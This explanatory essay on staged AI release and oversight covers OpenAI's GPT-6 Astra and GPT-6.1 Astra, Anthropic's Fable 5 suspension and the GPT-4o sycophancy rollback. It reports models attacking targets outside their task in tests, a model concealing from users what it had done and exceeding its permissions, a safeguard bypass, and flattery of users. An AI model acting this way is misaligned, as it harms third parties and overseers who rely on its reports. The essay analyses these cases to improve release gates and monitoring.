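OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that users could have it do defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, but that the company blocked most users from creating exploits. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop a customer's task, and warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The restriction on hacking help directly reduces the danger from malicious users. It does less to prevent unauthorised actions by the agent itself, because a customer who asks only for ordinary coding still runs an agent with Astra's abilities. For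 that risk, the decision to release depends on the model's training and the monitors.

The timing of OpenAI's documentation is harder to defend. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August 19, the company was rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI paused some of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On September 1, it published in one announcement the Critical rating, an account of the safeguards such a model needs, and its conclusion that Astra's safeguards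 were sufficient. OpenAI may have settled the standard internally beforehand, but outsiders can't confirm that the criteria came before the results.

### Why a later test gave a different answer

On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results that looked much worse for Astra. In a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

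| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trap test | Runs in which the model tried to reach forbidden targets | 56% | 0% |
| UK institute's simulation | Runs in which the model completed an attack outside its task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The institute's figure is a poor estimate of what happens in the released product, because the institute tested without the classifiers, which might block many of these attacks. Their absence doesn't explain why Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in one test and worse in the other, since OpenAI's trap test also ran without working cyber safeguards.

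Part of the answer may be that OpenAI counted attempts and the institute counted completed attacks. A model has to be both willing and able to complete one:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of the institute's runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. Successful attacks would then occur in 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and about 29% of Astra's. These attempt rates are invented, but the example shows that a more capable model can do worse on the institute's measure even if it is no more inclined to attack.

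This can't account for the whole difference, because Astra made no attempts in OpenAI's test and must have made some in the institute's. The situations differed. OpenAI modelled its trap on the July incident, after it had put particular effort into training Astra to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. Astra may have learned to behave better in situations like that one than in others. The institute's scenario may also have made the boundary less obvious, or led Astra to believe that an attack was part of the exercise. The pre-release version that the institute tested may also have differed from the one in OpenAI's results.

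OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by running both models on both tests, with the classifiers on and off, and counting attempts and successes separately. If the released version attempted few attacks, or the classifiers stopped nearly all of them, the decision to release it would stand. If many attacks succeeded, OpenAI would have grounds to narrow the agent's permissions. Either way, OpenAI's result of zero should support only a narrow claim in a safety case, that Astra did not misbehave in one kind of situation that had led its predecessor to misbehave.

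OpenAI's evidence also changed after the release. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added the model's results on the new versions. Developers should improve their tests, but they also need a rule for what happens when a released agent does badly on an improved test. Without such a rule, developers apply the gate only once, using the evidence they have at the time.

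### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In an interview with the Wall Street Journal that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and worse at staying within its authorised scope. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

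Exceeding permissions and concealing it are both serious faults in an agent, and they are worse together. Suppose the coding agent exceeds its permissions in one task in 1,000 and tells the customer nine times out of ten. At one million tasks a day, it would leave 100 violations a day undisclosed. If it exceeded its permissions twice as often and disclosed only half the violations, that number would rise to 1,000, because violations would double and the share concealed would increase fivefold.

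OpenAI chose redesign over abandoning the whole project. It hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. This makes sense if the faults came from training done after the base model was built. If they came from the base model, more training might hide them, so the next version should be tested for deception in ways its trainers haven't seen.

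The comparison with GPT-6 Astra gave OpenAI a clear reason to refuse, because it would have been hard to justify replacing a model with a less honest one. A developer that forbids releasing a version worse than the last also needs a fixed limit on the rate of unwanted actions, because small increases can add up. If its tests can't detect a 10% rise, seven releases in a row could each pass while the rate nearly doubles (1.1⁷ is about 1.95).

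This refusal is better evidence of a working gate than any written policy, because OpenAI gave up the planned release of a finished model. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described it as a normal part of business and said the model wouldn't have been good for users. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to refuse. It would have found it harder to refuse a model that customers loved and that failed only because it posed a risk to other people.

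## Widening release in steps, and withdrawing it

Once an agent passes the gate to public release, its developer must still decide who gets it first, what they may do with it, and how to withdraw it if it causes harm. AI developers first argued publicly about these choices in 2019, over a model that could only write text.

### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. The company first published the version with the fewest parameters (the numbers that training sets), then the three larger versions over the next nine months.

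| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement and a research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, to help others build detectors and study bias |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a standard agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

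OpenAI didn't set out this plan at the start. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called releasing only the small version an experiment in responsible disclosure. The company adopted the term "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review. In August, OpenAI said that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan to release the largest one.

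Four research partners studied the models between steps. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a ten-point scale, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI treated the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect the model's writing.

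Detection remained unsolved when OpenAI took the last step. Its detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company had said in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine articles would flag 50,000 in every million, compared with 100 at an error rate of 0.01%.

Some AI researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. A more practical objection was that other people could build the same model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could replicate it whatever the company released.

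The delay gave researchers time to study the larger versions before the public had them. But it is unclear whether the precaution was necessary, because OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence that it had happened, and admitted that its monitoring would probably miss skilled groups such as state hackers.

### Limiting who gets what

Anyone could download each version of GPT-2 and keep it. Developers of the most capable closed models now keep them on servers that they or their cloud partners control, so they can choose who uses them, change the safeguards and switch off access.

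The narrowest kind of release goes to vetted testers. Anthropic began this way with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability. In June 2026, it widened access to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Before then, a group of outsiders had gained access without permission. The developer therefore has to secure every account and contractor that can reach the model, as well as vet organisations.

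A research preview is an early version that a developer offers to learn from how people use it before settling on a final product. Previews differ in how many people have access. Mythos Preview went to selected organisations, while other companies open their previews to the public.

A developer can also grant access by profession. OpenAI's programme for security workers, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks, and Red is for authorised specialists who need to build and test exploits. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal attestations. From September, it also required individual users to have hardware security keys.

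These checks make it less likely that a malicious person gets access, but they don't restrain the agent. IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* reports a test in which GPT-6 Cyber, a model for Red users, could attack services outside its task. Without an extra safety instruction, it left them alone in 99.93% of runs and attacked them in about seven of every 10,000.

Finally, a developer can offer the same model to different users with different safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was for general use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small error would be less likely to let a dangerous request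 through.

Removing one safeguard may change very little if another still applies. When OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced hacking requests, the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue, which removed the outer classifiers, completed only 2.0% because the model's own training still led it to refuse most requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. A developer should therefore measure what each tier can do before deciding who gets access to it.

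OpenAI combined several of these methods for Astra and the specialist model that followed it.

| Stage in 2026 | Users | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | OpenAI staff | A restricted period of internal use, then wider use as a coding agent |
| From September 3 | Selected Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days | General use and basic defensive work, but no help with creating exploits |
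| Initial advanced access | A small group of testers, including the US government | Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities |
| Next step | Approved defenders in Daybreak Blue | Wider defensive use |
| From November 5 | Selected Daybreak Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber, for finding and testing serious flaws |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the restricted internal period, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) gives the order of the public launch. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that the advanced testers were people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI wouldn't name them, but said it would extend access to Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and preventing misuse. It gave reporters no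 numerical threshold for this condition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a later expansion met it.

Google moved faster with Gemini 4 Argon. On September 30, it opened the model to a small group working on cyber defence and planned to widen access once it judged Argon robust enough, according to Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The group came through Google's Fairwind programme, which vets organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Users of the free Gemini app still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

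Charging for access limits the number of users but doesn't reveal what they intend to do. The cheaper of the two Gemini subscriptions that included Argon cost $20 a month in the US, which wouldn't deter a serious criminal.

The choice of early testers also affects what a developer learns. Security specialists are good at finding dangerous abilities, but like the developer's own staff, they aren't typical users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board choose the early users, partly so that testers can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

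### How large a step should be

The hypothetical coding agent will eventually handle one million tasks a day, and its first public step gives it 1% of that traffic, or 10,000 tasks. Suppose one task in 50,000 fails harmfully. The agent then causes an average of 0.2 harmful failures a day, and the chance of at least one in *d* days is:

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^(10,000*d*), or about 1 − e^(−0.2*d*)

This reaches 95% after 15 days. If the company notices only some of the failures, it has to wait longer:

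days needed = 3 / (tasks per day × failure rate × share noticed)

If the developer notices 30% of harmful failures during a limited release, it needs 50 days to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one. About ten would occur in that time, compared with 20 a day if the agent were released to everyone.

The company had planned a 30-day step, which is long enough if it notices every failure. At a 30% detection rate, it has about a one-in-six chance of noticing none and wrongly concluding that the agent has a clean record. It could extend the step to 50 days or improve its monitoring. If it noticed 60% of failures, it would need only 25 days, during which about five failures would occur.

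The agent causes the same number of failures before the company has a 95% chance of noticing one, whatever the size of the step. That number is three divided by the share of failures the company notices, whether the tasks take 50 days or a few hours. Small steps help because the agent causes fewer failures in the time it takes to notice and respond. If a customer reports a failure three days after it happens, the agent will have caused an average of 0.6 more failures at 1% of traffic, compared with 60 at full release.

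The company can use the same reasoning to choose the next step. If it notices every failure and sees none in 30 days at 1% of traffic, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of one failure in 100,000 tasks. At 10% of traffic, that would mean at most one failure a day. Another 30 days without failures at 10% would lower the limit to one in a million, or at most one failure a day at full release. Tenfold steps would therefore keep the possible harm roughly constant. If the company noticed only 30% of failures, each step would have to last 100 days to give the same assurance.

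All of this assumes that the first customers resemble later ones. The company should choose its 1% at random from the customers it plans to serve, since volunteers may be more careful than other customers. Even with a random sample, the company will learn little about attackers, who may not try the agent until it is widely available.

### When to stop

Stopping rules should specify how much evidence of harm is enough to halt or reverse the expansion. Suppose the company will tolerate one harmful failure per million tasks, and a 30-day step at 1% of traffic covers 300,000 tasks. An agent exactly at that limit would cause an average of 0.3 failures per step. If the company notices 30% of failures, it would see an average of 0.09. It would see at least one failure in about 9% of such steps, and at least two in only about 0.4%.

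| What the company notices | What it does |
|---|---|
| No harmful failure | Completes the planned number of days before admitting more customers |
| One failure that it can fully reverse | Admits no more customers, removes the permission involved and searches the records for similar cases |
| A second such failure | Returns to the previous version and starts a redesign |
| Any failure that harms outsiders or that nobody can reverse | Withdraws the agent immediately |
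| A fault in the monitoring | Pauses the agent, and doesn't count the unmonitored days |

One failure justifies searching the records, because at a 30% detection rate the company misses, on average, more than two failures for each one it sees. The last two rows don't depend on the failure rate. If the agent has harmed an outsider, waiting for a second case to get better statistics would put other people at risk.

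### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a small trial can fail when the developer measures the wrong thing. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version did well on offline evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of users who have the old one. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none had specifically reported flattery, and no release test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and launched the update.

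The A/B test was a small release to real users, as staged development recommends. But people often enjoy flattery, so their approval was a poor way to detect it. In the step-size formula, the share of failures noticed was close to zero, so extending the test by any reasonable number of days would not have helped.

OpenAI also believes that several changes caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial when it tested them separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and the combination of changes may have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. A developer that tests changes separately therefore also has to test the final combination.

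OpenAI reversed the release in two steps. It had begun the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the faulty version.

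The quick change of instructions was a sensible stopgap. The developer of a coding agent could prepare a similar one, such as a switch that removes the agent's permission to merge code while engineers restore the old version. If the agent caused 20 harmful failures a day, a 24-hour rollback without that switch would allow about 20 more.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery and promised to treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions earlier. The promise to block launches matters most, because the company had a warning before this launch and chose to proceed.

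### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew both three days later in response to a US government order imposing export controls. The order took effect at once and required Anthropic to deny the models to foreign nationals, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

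The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration, and that the method exposed none of Mythos 5's unusual abilities.

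According to a timeline by Agentpedia, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw, while Anthropic disputed how serious it was and objected that the process was opaque. Anthropic's comparison with other models is relevant evidence, but it comes from a company with a large commercial interest in the dispute.

On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a limited set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, after about 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, and government researchers had tested the classifier. It also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests, which Fable passes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

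A developer can't plan for every government order, but it can prepare to withdraw access from some users while keeping it for the rest. Anthropic could distinguish its Mythos partners from Fable's general users, but not foreign nationals from Americans. A company that knew more about its customers could have withdrawn access from fewer of them, though they would have had somewhat less privacy.

Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards. The draft scale rates a bypass method by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A scale like this would help a developer set withdrawal rules before a dispute begins, though two parties could still disagree about how to score the same method.

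### Releases that nobody can take back

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o, and Anthropic could suspend Fable 5, because each company controlled access to its model. Neither could have withdrawn its model after publishing the weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. People who download the weights can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the model after the developer withdraws it. Paul Roetzer said of the GPT-4o update, in comments quoted by Marketing AI Institute, that nobody could have rolled back an open version.

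OpenAI could therefore stop its staged release of GPT-2 before the next version, but it could not withdraw a version it had already released. A developer can first offer a model through its own servers, study how people use it and publish the weights later, but the weights may leak before then. In 2022, Stability AI gave people hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before it planned to publish the weights. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which notes that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or years.

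Supporters of open weights can reply that permanence also protects users. A company can't suddenly raise the price of a downloaded model, make it refuse more requests or switch it off under a government order. Forlini reports that Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model while responding to the July attack, after Anthropic's models refused to help. This is a good argument for publishing models whose worst likely misuse is tolerable. But a developer would have to be confident in its decision before publishing a model that can break into well-protected systems, because it couldn't withdraw the model if later evidence showed the decision was wrong.

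Withdrawing a model also doesn't repair the harm it has already done. Restoring the old GPT-4o couldn't undo decisions that people had made on the updated version's advice. If the coding agent had caused ten failures over 50 days and the company had noticed three, the other seven could remain in customers' software after the rollback. The company needs records of which version handled each task so it can search for similar failures and warn the customers affected.

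### Defenders who have to wait

Restricted release also keeps useful abilities from people who would use them well. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models often refused security workers' requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate defensive work. Even approved users can find the limits too tight. In one test of exploiting known flaws, Astra refused every task under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

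Some researchers say that Daybreak Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) makes the related argument that large companies can pass the checks and examine their own systems, but also depend on open-source code maintained by volunteers without security budgets. Those volunteers may face a flood of newly discovered flaws and, later, attackers with similar models. O'Shei still considers restricted access a practical response, because attackers could use an open service faster than maintainers could review their code.

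OpenAI lets individuals as well as companies apply to Daybreak. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. The company also searches open-source software for flaws at its own expense. The Vanguard USA reports that one such effort prepared patches for 948 potential problems in the widely used Linux operating system, at a cost of $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per problem, which few volunteers could afford.

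There is also evidence that the access helps those who get it. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a European review that used several companies' models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% of those as genuine. This result supports the critics as well as OpenAI, because the more useful the models are, the more an excluded maintainer loses by waiting.

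A head start for defenders is worth delaying everyone else's access only if the defenders can use it to repair their systems. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives hospitals, governments and telephone companies early access so that they can do this. Argon's first group had the model to themselves for 13 days. A hospital that installs software updates once a month could find a flaw on the first day and still be exposed when paying customers got the model. Developers should therefore base the length of a head start on how long defenders take to install repairs, and restrict dangerous abilities in the general version until that time has passed.

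## Who decides, and who checks the decision

In almost every case so far, the company that built a model also decided whether it could advance to the next stage. The main exception was the US government's order against Claude Fable 5, which came after the release. A company knows its own model best, but it also has a financial interest in approving it.

### How a decision moves through a laboratory

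OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company makes and checks decisions. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews both, judges how much risk would remain and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

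The people who study the evidence most closely can therefore advise against a release but can't prevent one. The board committee has more power, but it depends on staff and executives for the information it needs. If it learns of a problem after a launch, it can only limit further damage.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. Under it, OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This is a good habit for any developer. The company with the hypothetical coding agent could record that its approval of the agent lapses if customers start to accept more than 5% of planted bad requests. Anyone who noticed the change could then point to a decision the executives had already made.

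Anthropic gives more of the responsibility to two named people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy in force in May 2025, they made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They also proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the Trust was due to appoint three of the five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors in all.

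Naming an officer makes clear who is responsible for a bad decision. In November 2026 the officer was Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A co-founder probably understands the models better than an outside director would, but has more to lose from a long delay.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework gives three examples of bodies that might approve a response plan: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It doesn't specify which of them makes the final decision, so outsiders would find it hard to tell who had approved a release that went wrong.

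### Why a company may be too lenient

A company can make a decision that is bad for the public even if no one there is careless or dishonest. Suppose the coding agent would earn $2 million a day, and the safety team asks for another 30 days of testing, which would cost the company $60 million. The delay would prevent an expected $100 million of harm, but the company would have to pay for only $20 million of that. The rest would fall on outsiders who are never compensated. The company therefore does better by releasing the agent now, although society as a whole would be $40 million better off if it waited. If the law made the company pay for more than 60% of the harm, it would have a financial reason to wait.

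Competition gives developers another reason not to delay a release, since customers may switch to a rival and stay there. Anthropic and OpenAI both account for this pressure in their safety policies.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

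Anthropic had also changed an earlier promise. In 2023, it sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and committed to define each level before it reached the one below. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Obsolete reports that by then Anthropic had published general capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

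OpenAI's exception allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It rests on a similar argument, that one company's refusals prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere.

That argument has some force when the danger is misuse, but much less when the danger is the agent itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm to Hugging Face didn't depend on whether another laboratory had a worse sandbox. A second careless developer means more break-ins, so a rival's poor containment gives a company no reason to relax its own.

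There is also a respectable case for changing safety policies often. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares early commitments to a minimum viable product, a first version that a company tests and improves. He thinks rigorous risk management could take decades to mature, which would be too slow for AI. He would prefer critics to ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle their listed open questions, rather than complain about a lack of rigour.

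This approach applies staged development to the rules themselves, and it needs the same discipline. A developer that rewrites a commitment should publish the old text beside the new, explain which risks the change increases or reduces, and have someone outside the company review any change that loosens a rule. A revision deserves the most suspicion when a model is about to break the rule being revised.

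### Refusals that cost money

The events of 2026 are also evidence that these companies will sometimes accept a loss. OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

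On November 30, Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

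Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic also kept releasing products on schedule, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. But Tech Trenches concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the October prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, though its exact length is hard to confirm.

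Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because a major index was adding the company that day and index funds had to buy the stock.

These refusals show that a safety objection can prevail inside a company, but not how often companies overrule one, because a company has little reason to publicise a warning it overruled. Someone from outside has to read the internal records to find that out.

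### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

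CNA reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outside evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

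Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow questions | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More internal information | Their findings, without approval but with redactions that they can challenge in public | None |
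| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff can | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The right to publish matters as much as the access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. First-tier evaluators have no such protection, so if one publishes nothing, it may have found nothing or Anthropic may have refused permission. Earlier in October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

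In a separate METR project, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to learn how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

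His reason is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. Readers can't see the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. An outside check is useful because a reviewer with the same evidence can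 interpret a company's threshold differently than the company does.

Critics doubt that six people are enough. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined procedure, while METR's group will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He would still rather have the six than no one, and he proposes judging Anthropic by whether the number grows as its models become more capable.

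Some arithmetic supports him. Six people working 40 hours a week could read 480 long agent runs a week if each run took half an hour and they did nothing else. If they found no misconduct in a random sample of that size, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one run in 160 contains any. That is enough to expose a common problem that the company has missed or played down, as long as the evaluators choose the sample, but it would reveal little about a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs.

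A larger team wouldn't answer the complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though it accepts free access to models. Even an unpaid evaluator may worry that if it publishes harsh findings, the company will invite someone else next year. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, for instance, lasts four months.

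Other industries usually address this by having a public body decide who is qualified. Two California bills would move in that direction. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules on registration, independence and transparency for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature by September 9, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed them. A regulator could go further and assign evaluators to companies for fixed terms, so that evaluators would not have to please a company to keep their access.

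Even then, the evaluators could only publish. The terms that Anthropic announced don't give METR a vote on whether a model advances.

### What the law requires at each stage

Governments could provide the missing power to refuse approval. So far, their rules mostly require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents, and the rules apply most clearly to models that the public can use.

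The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and submit a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. But the act's duties depend on a developer placing its model on the European market, and it is less clear how they apply to a model the developer keeps in-house.

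California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It covers internal deployment more directly than the European rules do. The framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight, and developers must send the state summaries of their assessments. Developers don't need the state's permission to train a model, use it internally or release it.

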